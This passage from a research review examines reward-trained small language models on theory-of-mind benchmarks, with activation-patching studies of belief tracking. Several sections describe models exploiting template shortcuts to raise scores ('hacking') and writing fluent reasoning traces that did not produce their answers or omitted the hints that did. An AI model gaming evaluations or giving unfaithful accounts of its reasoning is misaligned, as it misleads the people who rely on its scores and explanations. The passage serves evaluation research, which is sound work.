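| 3B, reward-trained | 6.24 | 5.72 | 0.598 |
| 7B-1M, untrained | 5.58 | 4.71 | 0.515 |
| 7B-1M, reward-trained | 6.87 | 7.47 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.37 | 5.20 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 7.57 | 6.98 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.61 | 7.92 | 0.826 |

The 7B-1M model's improvement fits the claim that it learned to track beliefs. Most of the improvement is in factual alignment, where the trained model overtook GPT-4o.

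The 3B model's improvement is harder to reconcile with the rest of the study. Lu and colleagues count it among the models whose reasoning collapsed into shorter, less meaningful text, but GPT-4.1 graded its traces higher after training. Its overall gain was almost as large as 7B-1M's, and its gain in coherence was larger. Its trained traces also scored higher than those of GPT-4o-mini and the untrained 7B-1M.

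One possible reason is the grading method. GPT-4.1 received the correct answer for both scales, but it did not receive the story for the coherence scale. Without the story, it may rate a trace as coherent because the trace ends with the right container, and far more traces did so after training. Shorter traces also make fewer claims that could contradict each other or the story. These effects would raise the 7B-1M score, and they would raise a model's score even if it had learned nothing about belief tracking. Grading only the traces with right answers, before and after training, would remove some of this bias.

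It is also possible that the 3B model did improve and the label fits it badly. Its traces on the tomato and pumpkin stories each contain a false statement, but they include who last saw the object and where, which the 0.5B and 1.5B traces on the tomato story don't. Lu and colleagues give no judge scores for the 0.5B and 1.5B models, so the evidence that those models collapsed is the length of their responses and the printed examples.

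### Giving the traces to another model

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps another model answer the question. They gave GPT-4o-mini the story, the question and a trace written by a different model, and had it think step by step and answer. If the trace contains sound reasoning, GPT-4o-mini should do better with it than without it.

GPT-4o-mini scored 30.5% alone, 91.83% with traces from the reward-trained 7B-1M model, and 76.17% with traces from the reward-trained 3B model. A trace usually ends by stating the answer, which GPT-4o-mini could have copied, so Lu and colleagues repeated the test with the concluding sentence removed. The scores fell to 77.33% with the 7B-1M traces and 55.83% with the 3B traces, which left about three quarters of the original gain for the former and a little over half for the latter.

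Removing the last sentence doesn't remove the answer, however. The 7B-1M trace on the tomato story ends with the statement that Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope. Without that sentence, the trace still mentions the red envelope five times, the blue bathtub three times and the red bucket once. Three of the five red envelope mentions are in explicit statements that Ella thinks the tomato is there. GPT-4o-mini only needs to see that the question ends with what Ella thinks and copy the container next to her name to answer correctly.

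The 3B model's trace on the same story gives away more of the answer. With its conclusion removed, it names the red envelope three times and no other container. It gets Benjamin's last sighting wrong, but GPT-4o-mini could still get the right answer from it.

The 7B-1M traces could help GPT-4o-mini in several ways. If the trained model has worked out the answer by some route the trace doesn't show, the trace will tend to mention the right container often, which leaks the answer to GPT-4o-mini. The traces also contain a record of moves and departures that GPT-4o-mini could use to work out the answer itself, and hints about the dataset's conventions, such as the remark that a private conversation doesn't change what the others believe. The scores combine all of these effects. Pairing each trace with a different question about the same story could separate them, because a record of who saw what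 helps with any question about that story, whereas a leaked answer helps with only one.

Oh and colleagues repeated the test with a different kind of trace, a single if-then rule that models were trained by reward to write before answering. In one story, Noah leaves a patio and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry. The 14B model wrote that if Noah leaves before the move, he will search in the sweater's last known place. The 0.5B model wrote that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket. That rule names the right answer, but it is nonsense and a reader would have trouble using it. Rules from models of 1.5B or smaller lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Rules from larger models raised it, except that the 3B model's rules didn't help on Hi-ToM. These results agree with Lu and colleagues' finding that larger models write more useful traces. They don't settle whether the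 gains come from leaked answers, because many of the rules also name the container.

### The same scores without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues then trained the same models by answer-only fine-tuning. With all 3,200 questions, the results were as follows.

| Model | Hi-ToM | Fourth-order | ToMi | ExploreToM plots | ExploreToM prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 81.00% | 88.17% | 77.79% | 89.68% | 69.89% |
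| 1.5B | 80.50% | 86.17% | 76.33% | 93.53% | 74.67% |
| 3B | 87.00% | 92.67% | 79.55% | 95.78% | 74.95% |
| 7B | 87.33% | 94.00% | 80.85% | 95.97% | 77.95% |
| 7B-1M | 86.50% | 93.67% | 81.10% | 95.12% | 75.61% |

On fourth-order questions, the 0.5B model scored 88.17% after fine-tuning and 85.83% after reward training. The 7B-1M model scored 93.67% and 94.50%. On Hi-ToM, the 1.5B model scored 80.50% and 79.17%. These small differences mean little, because fine-tuning scores vary a great deal between runs. When fine-tuned on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 questions, the 7B-1M model scored 86.33%, 64.67% and 93.67% on the fourth-order test. The drop at 1,600 questions probably reflects this variation rather than a loss of theory-of-mind ability.

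Some later accounts overstate the gap between reward training and fine-tuning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that Lu and colleagues found that small models can suffer reasoning collapse and perform worse than fine-tuned ones. On the fourth-order test, reward training raised the 0.5B model's score by 62 points, leaving it 2.3 points below the fine-tuned model.

Oh and colleagues got much lower Hi-ToM scores from both methods, but the two were again close. Reward training with free reasoning brought their 0.5B model to 10.0% and their 7B model to 46.1%, while answer-only fine-tuning brought them to 9.4% and 49.4%. Averaged over four datasets and five sizes of Qwen model, reward training scored 67.0% and answer-only fine-tuning 66.7%. The answer format is a likelier cause of the low Hi-ToM scores than the small training set, because models had to choose a letter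 from a list of options and give it in a strict output format. The untrained 0.5B model scored 1.5%, worse than random guessing among 15 options, so it was probably failing at the format as well as the question. The training set had only 720 Hi-ToM questions, but its size can't be the main cause, since the 0.5B model in Lu and colleagues' study reached 70.83% on Hi-ToM after fine-tuning on 800 questions in total.

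They also tried the stronger baseline that Zhong and colleagues describe, supervised training on written-out reasoning. GPT-5 mini wrote an if-then rule for each story without seeing the answer, and the models learned to produce the rule and then the answer. They scored 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for training on answers alone. Errors in GPT-5 mini's rules may partly explain the lower score. For the corn story, its rule concludes that Jackson believes Benjamin believes the corn is where Benjamin saw Charlotte put it, which is the green crate. But Jackson had left before Charlotte touched the corn.

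### What the fine-tuning scores imply about the tests

Even the smallest model reached 88% accuracy on fourth-order questions without writing out its reasoning. Lu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks may be solvable without the explicit simulation of mental states that their designers intended, though the fine-tuned models might still be tracking beliefs internally.

The scores make it plausible that the models used a simpler rule than tracking beliefs, at least on Hi-ToM. All five models scored higher on the fourth-order test, a depth they had not trained on, than on Hi-ToM as a whole, which mixes the orders. The same was true in 13 of the 15 fine-tuning runs, counting those with fewer training questions. People find deeper nesting harder, and a model that tracked beliefs with occasional mistakes should make more of them with four minds than with one. But a model that always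 answered with the object's location at the moment the first person left would produce this pattern, because in a single Hi-ToM scene that rule is right far more often for fourth-order questions than for first-order ones. The fourth-order questions were a separate test, so their stories may also have been easier for other reasons. Zhong and colleagues later measured how well simple rules do on the training stories themselves.

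On ToMi, which was not in the training mix, scores instead stayed between 76% and 81% in all 15 runs, regardless of model size or the number of training questions. That is well above chance, but more training data from Hi-ToM-style scripts and ExploreToM did not help with the remaining ToMi questions. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, later tested this kind of transfer more widely.

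Every model's score drops 18 to 21 points between the two ExploreToM columns, perhaps because the models had learned the fixed phrasing of the plots. The drop might also come from errors in the prose, because the language model that rewrites the plot can change who saw what. In the plot of the backstage story, Abigail moves a flashlight to a toolbox and then to a backpack, and Amelia sees only the second move. In the prose version, Amelia observes "these quiet adjustments", which a reader would take to mean both moves. A model that read the prose correctly could then be marked wrong on a question about Amelia, because the answer key comes from the plot.

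Lu and colleagues also tested their trained models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, to see whether the training had damaged other skills. Reward training barely changed the scores. The 0.5B model went from 47.99% to 45.49%, and 7B-1M from 91.13% to 90.83%. After answer-only fine-tuning, scores fell close to zero.

The fine-tuned models had probably learned to answer every question briefly, which makes it hard to solve problems with several steps of arithmetic. They may still have been able to do the arithmetic, and a prompt that made them write out the steps would test this. The same change that ruined their maths scores did no harm on the theory-of-mind tests, which is some evidence that written reasoning helps more on maths. The comparison isn't clean, because the models had trained on theory-of-mind answers and not on maths answers.

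The reward-trained 0.5B model wrote placeholder text where its reasoning about the tomato should have been, but it still solved nearly as many maths problems as before, which it could hardly have done without writing out steps. So the model could still reason in writing, and its reasoning collapse meant that it had stopped doing so on questions where this earned no extra reward.

### Two versions of the study

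The first version, from April 2025, was titled *Reinforcement Learning Unlocks Theory of Mind in Small LLMs*. Lu and colleagues concluded that reward training had improved the models' theory-of-mind reasoning and that a 7B model had "successfully tracked beliefs". They wrote that their results challenged the assumption that only very large models such as GPT-4 have strong theory of mind. They also said that the shortened responses suggested shortcuts in the datasets and advised caution in generating new datasets, but they presented this as a note for future research.

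The later version, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, focuses on that doubt. The training set and the steep rise in scores are unchanged, but the abstract now includes the comparison with answer-only fine-tuning, which Lu and colleagues call surprisingly successful. They now interpret the rise as reflecting a gap between benchmark accuracy and the kind of reasoning a model has learned, rather than as evidence of theory of mind. They suggest that small models in particular may be using other rules that fit the structure of the data.

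| | April 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | reward training gives small models theory of mind | benchmarks may not need explicit belief tracking |
| Which models collapse | "smaller than 3B" | 3B and smaller |
| 7B models | track beliefs | track beliefs, in traces that other models can use |
| Shortcuts in the data | a caution for future datasets | a likely explanation of the small models' scores |

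Lu and colleagues kept one claim from the first version, that the 7B model's reasoning tracks beliefs. Accuracy no longer supports this claim, because answer-only fine-tuning gives the same accuracy without any written reasoning. The remaining evidence comes from GPT-4.1's grades of the traces, their transfer to GPT-4o-mini and the printed examples. GPT-4.1 had the right answer when it graded, and the traces given to GPT-4o-mini could still contain the answer after the cut. The printed examples include one careful trace, on the tomato, and two that muddle departures. None of this shows that the 7B model's answers depend on what it writes. Testing that would require changing a trace, for example by altering one departure in the middle, and checking whether the model's answer changes too.

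## May 2025: whether a model can track beliefs without writing them down

When the reward-trained 0.5B model wrote placeholder words and then "red envelope", its answer came from its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, because the placeholder could not have supplied it. The activations might have included a record of who saw the tomato where, or only the output of a shortcut. The model could write a short or empty trace in either case, so reasoning collapse alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut.

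In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) looked for such a record inside three open chat models, used as their developers released them. They worked mostly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta, and repeated the work on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Of the 15 models they tried, only these three scored above 80% on both versions of their test.

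In a typical story from their dataset, CausalToM, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because the instructions say that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe. The model answers without a reasoning trace.

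### Swapping activations between two stories

Prakash and colleagues tested what information a set of activations carries by running the model on two stories, copying those activations from the second run into the first, and checking how the answer changed.

Suppose the question about the restaurant story is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is coffee. The second story, the donor, mentions Carla and her cup first and has different drinks, so the answer to the same question is tea. The donor's activations at the last token before the answer then replace those from the restaurant story. If they carry nothing relevant, the model still answers coffee. If they carry the answer itself, it answers tea. If they carry only the answer's position, "the first drink mentioned", the model looks up the first drink in the restaurant story and answers beer, which is wrong for both stories.

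Copying any layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, and copying layers after 56 changed it to tea. The model therefore works out which drink it needs to name before it retrieves the word.

Prakash and colleagues call the process behind this a lookback. The model stores a label next to a piece of information, and later uses a second copy of the label to find it again. They describe four steps:

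1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. (This has nothing to do with the order of a question.) Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. It copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", where they sit beside beer's own ID. It does the same for Carla, the cup and "coffee".
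3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs move to the last token. Attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier ones, finds the drink with the matching pair and brings back that drink's ID, "second".
4. Another lookback uses this ID to find the second drink and bring back the word "coffee".

They suggest that models learn to do this because a model reads the story before the question, and storing labels lets it answer whichever question comes.

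Each step predicts what a particular swap should do in the 70B model.

| Activations copied from the donor | Layers where the prediction holds | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Character and container words, with the drink words held fixed | 20–34 | the other drink in the story |
| Both drink words, each replaced by the other's counterpart | 33–38 | the other drink in the story |
| Last token | 34–52 | the drink in the position the donor points to |
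| Last token | after 56 | the donor's drink |

The last swap changed the answer as predicted in all 80 pairs of stories. For the other three swaps, the text gives the layers where the effect appears rather than a percentage. In the first row's swap, if the drink words are not held fixed, the stored labels and the copies in the question change together and still match, so the answer should stay the same, and it mostly did.

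### One character watching another

In the other version of the test, the story adds two sentences, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee, and Carla's belief about the bottle is still "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for these stories. The model attaches a label to the sentence about who can see whom and passes a copy to the words that follow. It then uses the two copies to retrieve information about the character being watched and adds it to what the watcher knows.

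The experiment paired a story in which one character cannot see the other's action with a story in which he can. Copying the activations of the visibility sentence from the second story into the first changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither copy worked alone, because each changed only one of two labels that had to match. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards.

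What the label retrieves is less certain. Prakash and colleagues think it retrieves the ordering ID of the character being watched, because blocking attention to the earlier sentences stopped the swap from working reliably. But they say stories with two characters can't settle the question.

A lookback counts as belief tracking, at least on these stories, because the model's choice of answer depends on who acted on which container and who could watch. Ordering IDs number things by when the story mentions them, but a lookback uses them only as labels, whereas a shortcut such as "pick the last container named" uses position to choose the answer.

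### How far the result reaches

These models had not had reward training on the stories, which are much simpler than those in Hi-ToM, with two characters and only first-order questions. The researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. None of the three models answered consistently when the stories had three characters and statements about who could see whom. The researchers found some evidence of the same process on BigToM, an existing dataset with true and false beliefs, but the information was in different parts of the activations.

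Each container in CausalToM is also filled only once, so the stories test whether a character knows something but don't include outdated beliefs like the one in the Sally-Anne test. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) comes closer to that test. In one of its items, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Carol should think the cup is blue.

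When Steele and colleagues edited the text so that Carol saw the other painter, the answer changed to match in 99% of 200 cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. The order of the painters was random, so always naming the last color would not have worked. Both are released models with no special training on belief stories. Models with 3 billion parameters failed the test. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw acted first or last, which suggests that it relied on the most recent color.

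The models whose traces collapsed in Lu and colleagues' work had 3 billion parameters or fewer. If Steele and colleagues' result holds for them, those models could not reliably reason from what a character saw before reward training began. They would have had to learn any belief tracking they did afterward from the 3,200 training questions.

Steele and colleagues also studied how models keep a belief separate from the truth. Given "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a small part of the activations at the question determines which color the model reports. Copying that part from a sentence about another object always switched the answer between the cup's believed and true colors and never introduced the other object's color. Removing it from OLMo-2-7B cut correct answers about the belief from 95.6% to zero. The same researchers found in *One mechanism for many mental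 spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) that models use similar mechanisms for paintings, past events and hypotheticals. A model can therefore keep Anna's belief separate from the truth without anything specific to minds.

### Nested beliefs

Evidence for silent tracking is weaker when questions nest beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories in which each added mind in the question depends on a different event. When two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, they were right only about 10% of the time on the questions most resistant to shortcuts.

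On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. Asked where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks the cake is, for example, a model might answer where A thinks B thinks it is. He et al. suspected in 2023 that GPT-4 skipped levels this way. You et al. tested the idea by hiding one paragraph of the story at a time from the model's attention. When an answer was correct, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question lowered the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17, making the answer at least 160,000 times less likely. When a model had answered a shorter question, hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3.

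The 0.5B model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on answers alone is more than 60 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, yet it answered 88% of fourth-order questions correctly. The comparison is rough, because the small model had been trained on similar stories and the large ones had not. Still, the result is easier to explain if the templated questions allow a simpler route to the answer than if a 0.5B model learned to track four characters' beliefs without writing them down.

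### Looking inside models trained on belief questions

Repeating these experiments on the reward-trained and answer-only fine-tuned models would be the direct way to decide between those explanations. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Zhong and colleagues examined attention maps of their reward-trained models, but attention maps don't establish how a model uses the information it attends to.

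Models probably have some of the machinery for tracking beliefs before reward training starts. *Mechanist* (2026) traces components that separate a person's belief from fact to the pretraining of a small model, Pythia-1B, and confirms their role by disabling them. General instruction tuning can then change how models represent beliefs. In base models, Steele and colleagues found that a component trained to control beliefs stated in the text also controlled beliefs inferred from what a character saw, with 74% or more of its usual effect. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B this fell to 47%, though an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 showed no such asymmetry. Reward training on belief stories might strengthen a model's ability to infer beliefs from what characters see, or teach it a rule that bypasses that inference.

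A method that takes less work is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes probes that read both the main character's belief and the true state of affairs from Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' answers. This matters because a probe alone tests only whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains.

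The closest work on fine-tuned models is about a different kind of belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes on fine-tuned models could recover the running estimates of an assistant program that updates on feedback. The model was trained to act on these estimates, and they are not the beliefs of a character in a story.

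### Fluent traces that did not produce the answer

A careful trace can also mislead if the model would have given the same answer without it. One test is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark favouring one option, and see whether the model switches to that option. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and an accurate trace should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reward-trained reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time.

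That experiment did not test belief stories, but a templated story resembles a question that always comes with a hint. If the first departure in the story is enough to work out the answer, a model could rely on it and still write several sentences about who saw what. Nobody would notice the shortcut from the score or the trace.

Models may also settle on an answer well before their reasoning trace reaches it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when each happens in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. The timing often differed, and in the most common mismatch the model kept reasoning after its activations indicated a settled answer.

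Some evidence on reasoning models is positive. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which they reported their reasons much more faithfully than ordinary models did, although it used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right. On Hi-ToM and similar tests, the answer-only fine-tuned models did as well without writing out any reasoning, so there is less reason to trust the reward-trained models' traces there.

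There is little direct evidence about belief questions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) quotes a summary of Claude's reasoning about an altered story in which someone moves a flower. The summary describes the story as a "classic false belief task" and ends with the wrong answer. The model seems to have recognised the familiar story and missed the alteration. The paper argues instead that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Either explanation could account for the wrong answer, and a summary may leave out the step that would show which is right.

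*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends editing the trace to see whether the answer changes. In the tangerine story, a tester could edit the trace so that Chloe leaves after Lily's move, then let the model finish. If the answer changes to the red bottle, the model is using the trace. If it stays at the blue pantry, the answer didn't come from the trace, and the tester still has to find out whether the model tracked beliefs or used a shortcut.

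The table uses the version of the story in which Chloe peeks through the window. In that version, belief tracking and the first-departure rule give different answers.

| | Tracking inside | Shortcut inside | Test that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound trace** | The trace lists correctly who saw what, and the answer depends on those facts | The trace is correct, but a rule such as first departure produced the answer | Add the peek and grade the final answer separately from the trace |
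| **Unsound trace** | The trace is empty or wrong, but what Chloe saw still determines the answer | The trace is empty or wrong, and the answer comes from wording or position | Add the peek, then swap the activations of that sentence between the two versions and see whether the answer follows |
| **Test that separates the two** | Check each statement in the trace against the story script's record of events | The same check | |

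## July 2025 to July 2026: transfer to unseen stories and question formats

Testing a model on material unlike its training data is easier than examining its activations. If reward training teaches a model to work out who saw what, its scores should also rise on stories from other sources and on other questions about the same events, whereas a rule that fits one script should raise scores only on stories that follow that script. Sarangi and Salam made this comparison in a July 2025 preprint.

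### Seven training mixes

Sarangi and Salam trained seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on each of the datasets Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, one on each pair, and one on all three. Each dataset contributed 900 questions. The Hi-ToM questions covered the first three orders of belief, plus some questions of fact. The FANToM questions offered two answers about a character with a false belief, and the researchers mixed in questions about true beliefs and plain facts so that a model could not do well by always choosing the same kind of answer. They used only the prose stories from ExploreToM.

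Training excluded three tests. OpenToM has different stories from the training data, and FANToM's list questions have a different answer format. The fourth-order Hi-ToM questions differ only in how deeply they nest beliefs.

The reward was 0.1 for the correct format, plus 1 for a right answer. Sarangi and Salam used REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO, a related algorithm. REINFORCE++ compares each answer with the whole training batch rather than with other answers to the same question. A question that the model always gets right has no effect on training under GRPO, but under REINFORCE++ the right answers still score above the batch average, so training keeps strengthening whatever produced them. Each model went through its data ten times, compared with twice for Lu and colleagues' models. For each model, the researchers kept the checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) that did best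 on validation questions from the training datasets.

| Trained on | Hi-ToM, orders 1–4 | FANToM, two options | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (step-by-step prompt) | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
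| Hi-ToM and FANToM | 71.7% | 93.0% | 59.5% | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | 81.2% | 24.0% | 83.2% | 61.2% | 45.9% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 42.5% | 91.0% | 79.0% | 56.9% | 43.6% |
| all three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

In the first three columns, models scored above 70% only on datasets included in their training. Training on one dataset barely improved scores on the others and sometimes lowered them. All three models trained without FANToM scored below the untrained model's 27.0% on it.

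The seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM, compared with 59.2% before training. The sampling error on the 600 questions is about two points, so none of the seven differs clearly from the untrained model.

Some OpenToM questions require an extra step beyond working out where a character thinks something is, such as judging how full or accessible the character would think a container is. A model could track beliefs correctly and still get that step wrong. The location questions don't require it. On second-order location questions, the model trained on Hi-ToM scored 42%, against 44% before training. The same training had raised its score on Hi-ToM's own second-order questions, which also ask for a location, from 48.3% to 77.5%.

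One possible exception was the model trained only on FANToM, which scored 90% on OpenToM's first-order location questions, up from 79%. But there were only 100 such questions, and a gap that large is likely to appear by chance somewhere in 28 comparisons (seven models on four kinds of question). The three models trained on FANToM and other data scored 83%, 74% and 75%.

### The same dialogues with a different question

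FANToM is a narrower test because the stories stay the same and only the question changes. Both the two-option and list questions depend on who was in the conversation when the subject came up. Training only on FANToM raised the model's score on the two-option questions from 27.0% to 91.5%, but its score on the list questions fell slightly, from 43.0% to 40.9%.

The greater difficulty of lists, where one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong, probably doesn't explain the result. If a conversation has four people and the model judges each one correctly 91.5% of the time, it would still get 0.915⁴, or about 70%, of the lists entirely right.

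A better clue is the model's starting score of 27.0% on the two-option questions, where random guessing would give 50%. The model was mostly picking the wrong option, which on a false-belief question contains the information that the character missed. The untrained model seems to have preferred the fuller answer, and training could have raised its score by reversing that preference. The added true-belief questions should have discouraged this, because the fuller answer is correct there. Still, a model might learn to tell the two kinds of question apart from a feature of the dialogue, such as a goodbye, without tracking who heard which fact.

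The averages for the list questions also obscure changes in opposite directions. After training on FANToM alone, the score for listing who could answer fell from 48.0% to 38.3%, while the score for listing who has the information rose from 38.0% to 43.4%. The model trained on all three datasets changed more, to 34.8% and 48.8%. The two questions should normally have the same answer, since the people who have the information are the people who can answer. A model that kept a record of who heard what should not get better at one and worse at the other.

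Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model learned a rigid mapping from one type of question to an answer. The model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on FANToM in 2023 was also inconsistent across question types.

### Scores that rise with the order of the question

Training on Hi-ToM carried over to fourth-order questions. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 scored 73.3%, 77.5% and 86.7% on those orders and 94.2% on the fourth. The untrained model did best on first-order questions and much worse on the third and fourth orders, as expected if deeper nesting is harder.

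To find out where the reversal comes from, Sarangi and Salam trained six more models on other selections of orders, with 900 questions each.

| Trained on Hi-ToM orders | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
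| 1 and 2 | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

Training on fourth-order questions alone lowered the score on first-order questions from 65.8% to 35.0%. A model that had learned to track four nested beliefs should also be able to track one. Sarangi and Salam think the models exploited regularities in the templates that predict the answer better at higher orders. They call this "hacking" but don't identify the regularities.

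One possible shortcut is to ignore the question and always answer with the object's location when the first person left. In a single scene with five people and no claims, this answer is correct whenever the question names the first person to leave. A question of order k names k of the five people, so this happens with probability k/5. That alone gives an accuracy of 20% on first-order questions, 40% on second-order, 60% on third-order and 80% on fourth-order.

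The rule gains more points when nobody has moved the object by the time someone in the question leaves. Suppose each person moves it half the time. For a second-order question, the earlier of the two named people is the first to leave the room in 4 cases out of 10, the second in 3, the third in 2 and the fourth in 1. The fixed location is then right with probability

0.4 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.2 × ¼ + 0.1 × ⅛ = 0.61

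The same sum for each order gives the first row below.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the location at the first departure (calculated) | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| Model trained on order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Model trained on orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The model trained only on order 4 scores within nine points of the calculated row at every order. It could have got nearly all of its score by ignoring the names in the question.

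The model trained on orders 1 to 3 must have been doing something more, since it got 73.3% of first-order questions right. Suppose it takes account of the names in a share c of questions, always correctly, and otherwise gives the fixed location. If r is the accuracy of the fixed location, then

score = c + (1 − c) × r

Solving for c gives 56% at the first order, 42% at the second, 41% at the third and 42% at the fourth. By this estimate, the model was no better at fourth-order questions than at second-order ones, and its score rose because the fallback answer was right more often. The fourth-order estimate is imprecise, because always answering with the fixed location would score only ten points below perfect and there seem to have been about 120 questions per order. A model could also take account of the names without tracking beliefs, by finding which of the named characters left first.

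By contrast, the model trained on orders 1 and 2 scores lower as depth increases, falling from 75.8% to 62.5%, but it still scores far above the untrained model on the third and fourth orders, which were not in its training. Always giving the fixed location would have scored higher on fourth-order questions, so the model was probably using a method that depends on the names and fails more often as the number of names grows. Of the eight models compared, this one looks most like a belief tracker, although the same script generated its training and test stories.

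### Checking the calculation against the Hi-ToM script

He and colleagues describe their script in enough detail to check most of these assumptions. The script randomly determines whether each of the five people moves the object. In the printed stories, people leave in the order the first sentence lists them rather than in random order. This doesn't matter, because the script picks the people named in the question at random, and the first to leave is among them with probability k/5.

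The script can also generate up to three scenes, with only some of the five people in the later ones. This can strengthen the pattern, because a nested belief depends on the last scene that everyone named in the question attended. In the tangerine story, for example, Chloe attends only the first scene, and the tangerine is in the blue pantry when the first two people leave that scene. It is in the blue pantry again when Olivia leaves the third scene before the others.

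| Order of the question | Possible groups of people named | Groups for which the answer is the blue pantry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| 2 | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| 3 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 4 | 5 | 5 (100%) |

Every fourth-order question the script could generate about this story has the same answer, the blue pantry, regardless of which four people it names or in what order. A model that learned to find the blue pantry would get all of them right.

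In half of the stories, characters make false claims. A private claim can change the answer only to a first- or second-order question, because higher-order questions name at least three people, including someone who didn't hear the claim. A model that ignored private claims would therefore lose points only at the lower orders, which would also make its scores rise with question order. A public claim can change the answer at any order, and the fixed location will then often be wrong.

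One of He and colleagues' figures doesn't fit the calculation well. In a single scene without claims, the answer to a second-order question should match the answer to the first-order question about the innermost person at least half the time, because half the time that person leaves first. He and colleagues report a match of only 30.9%. Claims and later scenes presumably account for much of the difference, but the mismatch means that the real stories vary more than the calculation assumes. The close fit with the model trained on order 4 may therefore be partly luck.

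He et al. checked that correct answers are spread evenly through the stories, but they pooled questions of all orders. The check would therefore not have revealed that fourth-order answers cluster around one early event while first-order answers are scattered.

### Why Lu and colleagues saw transfer

Lu and colleagues reported that their reward-trained models generalised to every theory-of-mind test they tried. Sarangi and Salam found almost no transfer to OpenToM or to FANToM's list questions. The two studies used similar models and rewards, and their results differ mostly because of the tests.

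| Test | Study | Relation to the training stories | Score after reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, fourth order | both | same script, deeper questions | rose sharply |
| Original Hi-ToM | Lu and colleagues | same script | rose sharply |
| ExploreToM plots | Lu and colleagues | same generator | rose sharply |
| ExploreToM prose | Lu and colleagues | same generator, with plots rewritten as prose | rose |
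| ToMi | Lu and colleagues | different script, similar sentences | rose |
| FANToM lists | Sarangi and Salam | same dialogues, new answer format | little change |
| OpenToM | Sarangi and Salam | different source | little change |

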